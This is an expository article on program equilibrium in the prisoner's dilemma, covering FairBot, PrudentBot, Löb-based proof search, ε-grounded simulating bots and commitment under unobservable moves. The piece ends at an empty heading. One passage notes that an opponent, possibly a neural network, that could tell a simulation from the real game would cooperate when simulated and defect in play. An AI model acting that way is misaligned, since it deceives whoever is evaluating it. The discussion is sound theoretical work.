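PrudentBot: *A* ↔ □*B* ∧ □(¬□⊥ → *T*)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ is the claim that PA is consistent. The last part of PrudentBot's rule expresses "PA+1 proves *T*" using only provability in PA.

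Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent acts the same way towards any two opponents that provably behave alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot compares source code, so it is not a modal agent.

### Working out a match world by world

There is a quick way to find out what two modal agents do without searching for any proofs. Imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and work out what each player does in each world, starting from the bottom. Two rules are enough:

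- "PA proves φ" is true in a world if φ is true in all lower worlds.
- "PA+1 proves φ" is true in a world if φ is true in all lower worlds, leaving out world 0.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every claim that something is provable is true there. It represents the hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and in each later world one more system is consistent. Logicians call this structure a Kripke frame, which the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes as a directed graph of possible worlds. If all these systems really are consistent, the players' actual actions are the ones they settle on as the world number increases.

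The acts of modal agents always settle. The claim "PA proves φ" is true in world 0, and if φ fails in some world, the claim is false in every world above it. Alex Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) uses this to show that a modal agent can change its act only finitely many times, since the act depends on a finite number of such claims.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" is automatically true in world 0, so FairBot cooperates there. DefectBot defects in every world, including world 0, so the claim is false from world 1 onwards and FairBot defects. PA proves only what holds in every world, so FairBot's cooperation in world 0 prevents PA from proving that FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove it because a statement only has to hold from world 1 onwards to be provable in PA+1.

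PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other in every world, starting with world 0. In world 1, FairBot cooperates because PrudentBot cooperated in world 0, and PrudentBot's first check succeeds because FairBot did too. PrudentBot's second check excludes world 0, so it has nothing to examine and also succeeds. In world 2, the second check covers world 1, where FairBot defects against DefectBot as required. Nothing changes in the higher worlds. If the second check used PA, it would also cover world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would then defect from world 1 onward, and FairBot from world 2 onward.

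Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first check always succeeds. In worlds 0 and 1, the second check covers no worlds, so it also succeeds and PrudentBot cooperates. From world 2 onwards, the second check covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails and PrudentBot defects.

| Player | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
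| FairBot | DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 onward, so it passes another PrudentBot's second check. Two PrudentBots therefore cooperate in every world, which means that PA proves they cooperate. Löb's theorem gives the same result for two FairBots.

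The method also helped produce PrudentBot. Before Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes these matches, the best candidate was an agent called Masquerade, which did nearly everything they wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot.

The full results for the four modal agents, with Row's payoff first, are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
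|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are in program equilibrium with each other. Mennen points out that the equilibrium is also strong, since the two players could not both do better even if they changed programs together.

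PrudentBot dominates FairBot within this table, because it gets at least as much against every opponent and more against CooperateBot. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an introductory article on these programs, says that PrudentBot dominates FairBot without limiting the claim to such a table, but this isn't true among modal agents generally. For example, MamaBear is a modal agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. Against MamaBear, FairBot gets 2 because it passes this test, while PrudentBot fails it and gets 1.

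### Why PrudentBot has to ask about DefectBot

PrudentBot's definition mentions a third program that isn't in the game, which seems clumsy. Barasz and colleagues hoped to avoid this, but they proved that no modal agent of rank 0, meaning one that mentions no third program, can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

To prove this, suppose that a rank-0 agent *X* and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that *X* does, so *X* must cooperate with FairBot in every world. FairBot then cooperates with *X* in every world too. CooperateBot also cooperates with *X* in every world, and a rank-0 agent has no other information about its opponent, so *X* must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

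A reader of the announcement suggested a promising alternative that is also subject to this limit. The agent defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that both players will act alike, and defects if not. It is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot. However, it defects in world 0, where PA proves contradictions, and that one defection makes FairBot defect in all the worlds above.

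The reader thought the fault might be FairBot's. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would be a CooperateBot, and defecting against it would be sensible. So FairBot in effect punishes the agent for what it would rightly do in a case that never arises. LaVictoire found this interesting but still felt strongly that a good decision theory should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. Neither had a proof that settles the matter, since it depends on what one wants from a player.

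### Why there is no best player

The obvious definition of the best program is one that gets at least as much against every opponent as any other program could. No program meets this definition, because for any program *X*, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except *X*. That opponent singles out *X* by its code, which a modal agent can't do, so this objection doesn't apply among modal agents. However, three further programs from the 2014 paper are obstacles to a best player even there.

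TrollBot cooperates with its opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. To get TrollBot to cooperate, a program has to cooperate with DefectBot, where it gets 0 instead of 1, so no program does as well as possible against both TrollBot and DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove more generally that if two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, then there is a third modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

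One could instead ask only that a program make the right move against each opponent it meets, even if others punish it for doing so. JustBot shows that no modal agent can meet this definition. It cooperates with *X* if and only if PA proves that *X* cooperates with FairBot. How *X* treats JustBot makes no difference, so the best reply is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns 3 against JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text can do this. A modal agent can't, because JustBot and FairBot cooperate with exactly the same opponents, and modal agents must treat programs that behave alike in the same way.

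Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some version of WaitFairBot. Each version has a number *K*. It defects in worlds 0 to *K*, just as DefectBot does, and after that it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated with it in every lower world from *K* upwards. The modal agent settles on defecting against DefectBot by some particular world. If *K* is larger than that, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot in world *K*, so WaitFairBot defects in every later world.

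A FairBot can cooperate with any one version of WaitFairBot if it searches for proofs in a strong enough system. Searching in PA+(*K*+1) makes it ignore worlds 0 to *K*, so it cooperates with WaitFairBot number *K* and still defects against DefectBot, but it fails to cooperate with number *K*+1. For every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, some version of WaitFairBot waits too long for the two to cooperate.

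The forum discussion produced a fourth example, UnfairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it, because it would have to cooperate with FairBot in every world and defect against UnfairBot in every world. In world 0, every claim of provability is true whoever the opponent is, so a modal agent must act the same way toward both.

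Modal agents face a worse problem in games such as matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Mennen shows that for any finite set of modal agents, another modal agent beats them all by waiting until each has settled on a move and then playing the winning reply. Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't help, because some finite set contains nearly all the probability, and another agent beats that set. The game therefore has no equilibrium in modal agents, but it has one if the agents themselves can randomise.

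Mennen also considers a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator gives a player 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each. The players could average 5 each by randomly choosing programs that ensure exactly one player exploits the other, and Mennen constructs an equilibrium in which they do. PrudentBot's behaviour is therefore a good target only when the players can't do better than mutual cooperation.

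Barasz and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every useful definition of the best modal agent. They suggest that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, since one shouldn't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. A commenter on the announcement was less sure, pointing out that people punish strategies they consider unfair, for reasons that can look arbitrary from outside. A later comment on Arbital's article concludes that the evidence now suggests there is no deeply useful kind of optimality for modal agents. That commenter had moved on to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to statements they haven't yet proved.

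### What PrudentBot gains when reasoning has a price

Now suppose each player loses a small amount ε from its payoff for every layer of provability in its rule. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its second check has one claim about provability inside another.

This breaks the equilibrium between two FairBots, because CooperateBot also gets 2 against FairBot and avoids the cost. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation at a cost ε lower. Among the four programs, the only equilibrium in which each player picks a single program is mutual DefectBot, where each player gets 1.

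A much better equilibrium exists if players choose their programs at random. Suppose that the other player submits CooperateBot with probability *c*, PrudentBot with probability *p* and FairBot the rest of the time, and never submits DefectBot. Your expected payoffs are:

| Your program | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2*p* |
| FairBot | 2 − ε |
| PrudentBot | 2 + *c* − 2ε |
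| DefectBot | 1 + 2*c* |

The first three are equal when *p* = ε/2 and *c* = ε. DefectBot then gets 1 + 2ε, which is less than the others' 2 − ε if ε is below one third. For example, if ε is 0.02, both players submit CooperateBot 2 per cent of the time, PrudentBot 1 per cent and FairBot 97 per cent. Each player expects 1.98 and would expect only 1.04 after switching to DefectBot.

No other modal agent does better against this mixture when ε is small. PrudentBot already plays perfectly against all three programs, so a better agent would have to play just as well with only one layer of provability, which is impossible. Such an agent would have to cooperate with FairBot in every world, including world 1, where its action can depend only on world 0. In world 0, FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with everyone, so the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot in world 1. CooperateBot acts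 the same way in every world, and without a second layer the agent can't distinguish later worlds, so it keeps cooperating.

PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot in this mixture is *c* − ε. It earns an extra unit from each CooperateBot but loses ε more for its reasoning, so it is worth submitting only if CooperateBots are common enough for *c* to exceed ε. CooperateBots benefit from the FairBots' checks on defectors without losing points for reasoning themselves, but a few PrudentBots are enough to remove that advantage.

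The mixture is unstable in a population where more successful programs multiply, because any small disturbance slowly grows. One critic in the forum discussion argued that this kind of drift would ruin any population of FairBots or PrudentBots. CooperateBots would accumulate unpunished, DefectBots would spread by exploiting them, and everyone would end up defecting. He preferred CliqueBots, which immediately punish every mutant.

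Simulations with small costs are more encouraging. Most populations that start with some of all four programs go through a cycle in which they consist almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. CooperateBots slowly increase, PrudentBots multiply by exploiting them, and FairBots then replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots rarely spread, because they do better than FairBots only when CooperateBots approach half the population, while PrudentBots do better than FairBots as soon as the proportion of CooperateBots exceeds ε.

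## Prediction by programs with limited time

FairBot's original search for a proof may never end. A programmer can prevent this by limiting the length of the proofs it searches. Alternatively, the program can simulate its opponent instead of searching for a proof, with a small random chance of cooperating at each step so that the simulations eventually end. Programs of either kind can cooperate with copies of themselves, and the main versions also cooperate with each other.

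### Searching up to a fixed length

Critch and colleagues call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(*k*) goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(*k*). It cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. The opposite program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defects only if it finds a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent defects.

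The limit matters even in the simplest matches. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. A DUPOC with a tiny limit defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

It is harder to see what two DUPOCs do against each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that two FairBots cooperate, but not a short one. Raising the limit may not help, because it also changes the programs and therefore the statement they have to prove. If the shortest proof that two copies of DUPOC(*k*) cooperate were always slightly longer than *k*, they would defect against each other at every limit.

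### Löb's theorem with lengths attached

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, ruled this out by proving a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. It counts characters instead of lines, since a three-line proof is of little use if its first line is too long for any computer to store. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. The theorem is:

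If the proof system proves that □ₙ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, where *n* = *f*(*k*), then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The proof system can express every computable function, as Peano arithmetic can.
- It can write the number *k* in roughly log *k* symbols. A billion takes thirty binary digits, but it would take about a billion symbols in a notation that adds one for each unit.
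- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof can mention a long expression many times without writing it out each time.
- The limit *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. If checking a proof inside the system takes a proof of proportional length, *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow every multiple of log *k*.

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem:

1. Choose a length *g*(*k*) that outgrows log *k* but stays well below *f*(*k*). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence *L*(*k*) that means "if *L*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)".
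2. Suppose *L*(*k*) has a proof that short. A somewhat longer proof confirms that the first one exists, and joining the two gives a proof of *p*(*k*). For large *k*, the result still fits within *f*(*k*) characters, so *p*(*k*) is true by the theorem's premise.
3. Step 2 establishes *L*(*k*) for all large *k* at once. It is a single general argument, so its length doesn't depend on *k*.
4. To turn it into a proof of *L*(*k*) for one particular *k*, add a line that puts that number into the general result. This takes about log *k* more characters, so the total is below *g*(*k*) once *k* is large.
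5. *L*(*k*) therefore has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, and *p*(*k*) follows.

The fourth step is crucial. The statement gets longer as the limit rises, but only by a few characters each time the limit doubles, so the limit eventually exceeds the proof's length.

For two DUPOCs, let *p*(*k*) be "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*)" and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. This implication is the theorem's premise, so two DUPOCs cooperate whenever *k* is above the threshold. Each player then gets 2, instead of the 1 they would get if *k* were too small to prove anything. The theorem does not specify how large the threshold is.

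Critch proves that two programs will cooperate, even if their code and limits differ, as long as both limits are large enough and each program always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does. Each program must also extend its search by an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about Bob's program has to mention that program, including its limit, which may be far larger than Alice's.

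Programs that act partly at random can also cooperate. Critch and colleagues define a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. If *q* is at least one half and the search limit is large, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. With *q* = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

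Two DUPOCs playing each other also give a concrete example of the disagreement between causal and functional decision theory. Suppose they run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Each settles on cooperation before the other prints anything, so neither program's output can affect the other's. A follower of causal decision theory might conclude that either program would do better to print "defect". As Critch points out, no program can ever defect against DUPOC while DUPOC cooperates, because DUPOC cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. A program that printed "defect" would have had different code, which DUPOC would have read beforehand.

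### A machine-checked answer for DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should do opposite things, but their proof checker did not treat the two actions symmetrically. A proof system usually encodes "cooperate" and "defect" as different numbers, so a statement about one might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

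In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by building a proof system in which the two acts are interchangeable. It consists of Peano arithmetic, two extra symbols for the acts, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two act symbols everywhere in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

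The swap also applies to programs. Exchanging cooperation and defection throughout DUPOC's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CUPOD. Statements about a program have to name it, and an ordinary code number would not change under the swap, so the names contain the act symbols, arranged so that swapping them turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. Swapping both programs in a match reverses both players' acts and leaves the result of every proof search unchanged.

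In a match between DUPOC and CUPOD, exchanging cooperation and defection in both programs turns each into the other, which gives the same match with the players' places exchanged. The two programs must therefore act differently. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the value of *k*.

CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither fact has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Each program therefore fails to find the proof it is looking for and takes its default action. The result holds for this proof system, and a system that treats cooperation and defection differently would need a separate argument.

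Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can confirm, with a proof of limited length, that one of its own proofs exists. Earlier work had assumed this. Critch and colleagues took the length of the confirming proof to be proportional to the length of the original. The Lean version establishes only a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough because the argument for Löb's theorem applies the bound only to proofs far shorter than *k*.

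The work also exposed a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had given its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example, but DIMCID defects against every program once its limit is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement DIMCID searches for, because it shows that the "if" part is false, and finding a proof of that statement makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whoever the opponent is.

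### Why some matches remain undecided

When a program's search for a proof fails, no proof exists within the search's length limit, but this fact may not have a short proof itself. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so its conclusion would be false, and a sound system has no proofs of false statements. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but every proof that it defects is longer than *k* symbols.

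One could prove that a search failed by listing every string of up to *k* symbols and checking that none of them is the proof it was looking for, but the list would be enormous. Certifying the failure can therefore require a longer proof than the search was allowed to consider, and nobody knows how much longer in general.

DUPOC runs into this problem when its opponent cooperates only because the opponent's own search has failed. For example, CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate back, DUPOC would have to prove, in at most *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of the same length fails. Both get 2 if DUPOC can prove this, but otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

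The answer depends on an open problem in logic. For any number *n*, the proof system can prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number of symbols in such a proof must be at least *n* raised to some fixed positive power. Nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough, but they would be if DUPOC could find its proof about CupodTrollBot.

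PrudentBot is the most important program affected. The unlimited version makes its second check in a stronger system than its first. A version that makes both checks in one system with one limit defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but whether two copies cooperate with each other is undecided.

The table shows what each player does in some of these matches, with the first-named program's act first.

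| Match | Outcome | Limits for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DefectBot | Defect, defect | All |
| DUPOC and CooperateBot | Cooperate, cooperate | All large enough |
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Cooperate, cooperate | All large enough |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Defect, defect | All large enough |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | Defect, cooperate | All |
| DUPOC and CupodTrollBot | Defect, cooperate or cooperate, cooperate | Undecided |
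| Limited PrudentBot and its copy | Defect, defect or cooperate, cooperate | Undecided |

Duclaux and colleagues paired twelve programs with one another and with themselves, which gives 78 matches. They determined the outcomes of 69 and traced their failure on the other nine to this consistency problem. They used the results in experiments on which programs spread through a population.

### Running the opponent with a chance of stopping

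A program that always runs its opponent and copies the result never finishes against a copy of itself. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a small change that solves this problem, called the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return run(X, GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. With probability ε, Alice's program cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's. Bob's also cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs Alice's again, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after *n* programs have started is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average length is 1/ε programs. If ε is 0.01, that is 100 programs, and the chance of needing more than a thousand is about one in 23,000.

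The chain can end only when some program cooperates without running its opponent. The program that was running it copies that act, and so does each program before it, back to Alice's original program. Bob's program goes through its own chain with the same result. Both players therefore always cooperate, however small ε is. Only one of the two programs needs an ε above zero, since that program will eventually end either chain.

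To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob keeps his program and Alice switches to one that cooperates against it with probability *q*. Bob's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a run of Alice's, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Alice starts from 1, gains 2 if Bob's program cooperates and loses 1 if her own does. Her expected payoff is:

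1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε)

If ε is below 1/2, Alice's expected payoff rises with *q*, so she does best by always cooperating, which gets her 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, she gets 2 whatever she does. If ε is larger, she does best by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.2, and one that cooperates half the time gets 1.6. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make the other player's cooperation worth more.

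The calculation assumes that Alice's program cooperates as often in a simulation as in the real game. This is reasonable because the program's only input in both cases is the code of Bob's program, so it cannot tell them apart. Similarly, Neal's participant in Newcomb's problem cannot tell whether they are the predictor's simulation.

Unlike DUPOC, the grounded FairBot can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

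### Do the two kinds cooperate with each other?

Alice might submit a DUPOC while Bob submits a grounded FairBot. Oesterheld shows that they cooperate, using a short argument in which the proof-based program can search without limit:

1. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, Alice's program cooperates, by its own rule.
2. If Alice's program cooperates, so does Bob's. It either cooperates outright or copies her.
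3. So if there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, it does cooperate. This is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates.

Alice's program finds the proof and cooperates, and Bob's does the same. For Alice, the match is much like playing a copy of herself, because Bob's program does whatever hers does, except that it occasionally cooperates outright.

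Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, but the program can receive its randomness as an extra input, a long string of zeros and ones. If ε is one in eight, the program cooperates outright when the first three digits are all zero. A proof then only has to cover two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

The result extends to CIMCIC, Critch and colleagues' program that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Its match with the grounded FairBot doesn't require Löb's theorem, because step 2 is the statement CIMCIC tries to prove. The result also extends to Oesterheld's relaxed PrudentBot, with a suitable threshold. Any two of these four programs are in equilibrium if ε is small enough for the payoffs. The result doesn't extend to CliqueBot, because it defects against all four.

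This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on both programmers choosing the same method, but it doesn't cover every program that simulates its opponent. DBot, one of the twelve programs in the Lean study, runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects only if the opponent cooperates there. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove this, DUPOC would have to show that its own search against DefectBot fails, so Duclaux and colleagues list the match as undecided. Oesterheld's result for PrudentBot relies on unlimited searches and a stronger proof system, so it doesn't settle what the limited version does.

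### More players and other bargains

The grounded FairBot runs one opponent at a time, and this method may fail to halt with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε more runs on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Running one opponent chosen at random avoids that problem, but a program may then be unable to determine which opponent to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can leave them alone or take 3 from one and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, each player gets 6. Suppose player 1's program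 runs player 2's program, which defects. Player 2 may be defecting unprovoked or punishing a defection by player 3, and player 1 can't tell which.

Cooper and her co-authors solve this by having each program determine how deep its simulations can go before it starts any. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers and count how many come before the first one below ε. A program that counts zero acts without running any simulations. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that each of them finds a smaller count. The simulations can't go deeper than the original count, so they end. The result resembles a repeated game with simulated rounds, in which each program can check the earlier rounds to see which one defected first.

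Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs which compare source code can support a wide range of outcomes. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others can't push them below, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, and that give everyone at least their minimum, are the result of some program equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz's programs are as fragile as CliqueBot, though, so Cooper and her co-authors asked how much of this range programs can support by simulating each other instead.

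With a shared source of randomness, simulation supports every combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions with a joint lottery, as long as each gets more than their minimum. In Mennen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who exploits a cooperator gets 10, a shared random number could decide who exploits whom, and each player would average 5. The programs have to treat any use of private randomness as suspicious. When a simulated program uses its own random numbers, the simulator records a special mark instead of that program's action, and the other programs can punish it.

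Some of these outcomes are impossible without shared randomness. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also defect and take 14, leaving any cooperators with nothing. It takes two pirates hiring lawyers to stop a defector, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, using a random number that the others' simulations only sometimes reveal. The other two detect the defection independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does, so they often fail to both hire lawyers when he defects. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 against pirates who respond with lawyers and about 10.66 against pirates who respond by defecting. Both are better than 10, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium. The paper proves that no program relying only on simulation can do better in this game without shared randomness.

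The difficulty disappears when the effect of each player's act on everyone's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, as in the game with players 2 and 3. A player who defects with some probability gains 5 each time, but loses 3 when player 1 punishes the defection and 3 more when the other player stops cooperating. Almost all defections are detected if ε is small, and cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below one sixth.

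The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 has the same structure, since a player always gains 2 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. Without shared randomness, two players can therefore support any payoffs above 1 that they can reach by randomising independently, including unequal ones. For example, if Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time, she gets 1.2 and he gets 2.4 on average, and some pair of simulating programs is an equilibrium with these payoffs.

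### Computing costs and access to the opponent

A search through strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so DUPOC as written is too slow to be practical. Critch and colleagues said that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, but the more the two programs differ, the harder it is to guess that proof in advance. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left building them as an open problem. The Lean study doesn't solve this problem, because it proves what the programs would do but doesn't run their searches.

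Simulation is easier to program, and the original grounded FairBot needs only about 1/ε runs on average against a copy. The version for several players takes longer because each simulation starts several others. If at least two programs have an ε below one half, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Most of these runs repeat one another, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has the programs store and reuse results. The expected time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, if the programs' own rules are quick to compute. Simulation time also includes the opponent's own computation, so a grounded FairBot that runs a DUPOC has to wait for DUPOC's search to end.

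The two methods also need different things from the opponent. A proof-based player needs code that it can reason about. It defects if it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it treats an opponent with tangled code like a defector. This is a serious limitation when the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network. A simulating player doesn't need to understand how the network works, as long as it can run the network on inputs it chooses. But the copy it runs must be the same as the opponent that will play, and must not be able to distinguish a simulation from the real game. An opponent that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

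## When an earlier move cannot be proved to the other player

Suppose Alice made her move in a prisoner's dilemma yesterday and Bob makes his today. No record of her move survives, and Bob won't learn what it was until after he has moved. It seems to follow that Alice had no reason to cooperate. The argument has three steps:

1. Bob can make his move depend on Alice's only if he has evidence of hers, such as a recording or a witness.
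2. He has no such evidence, so he will do the same thing today whichever move she made.
3. Alice knew this yesterday. Whatever Bob was going to do, she would get one unit more by defecting, so she defected.

Bob has no more reason to cooperate than she had, so both get 1.

Game theorists usually treat a first move that the other players can't see as if everyone had moved at the same time. When one player commits to a move and the others see it before choosing theirs, economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can profit by fixing its output before its rival does. Conitzer (2016) says in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that if the others can't observe the leader's actions, Nash equilibrium is arguably the more natural solution.

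### When the second player might see the wrong move

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a slightly unreliable view of the first move can be as bad as no view at all. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game much like Bagwell's example. The payoffs, in German marks, resemble those of two firms deciding how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

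| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader earns more from a moderate output whatever the follower does, so if the follower can't see the leader's choice, the only equilibrium is for both to produce a moderate amount, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see it, her best reply to a large output is a small one, which gets her 2.40 instead of 0.80. The leader can then produce a large amount and get 4.80.

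Suppose instead that the follower gets a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99 times in 100. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always produces a lot. In such an equilibrium the follower would already know the leader's choice, so if she saw a signal of moderate output, she would assume the signal was wrong and still produce little. The leader would then do better by switching to a moderate output and getting 6.40. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where both produce a moderate amount, as if the follower saw nothing. Bagwell proved that this holds for any amount of noise, however small, as long as the follower always has a single best reply.

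Charging the follower a little to observe the leader's action has the same effect. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are then the same as when nobody can observe the action. A follower who is already certain what the leader did has no reason to pay.

These results seem to strengthen the case against Alice further, because if evidence that is 99 per cent reliable can be worthless, a move with no evidence at all looks hopeless.

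### Replies to Bagwell

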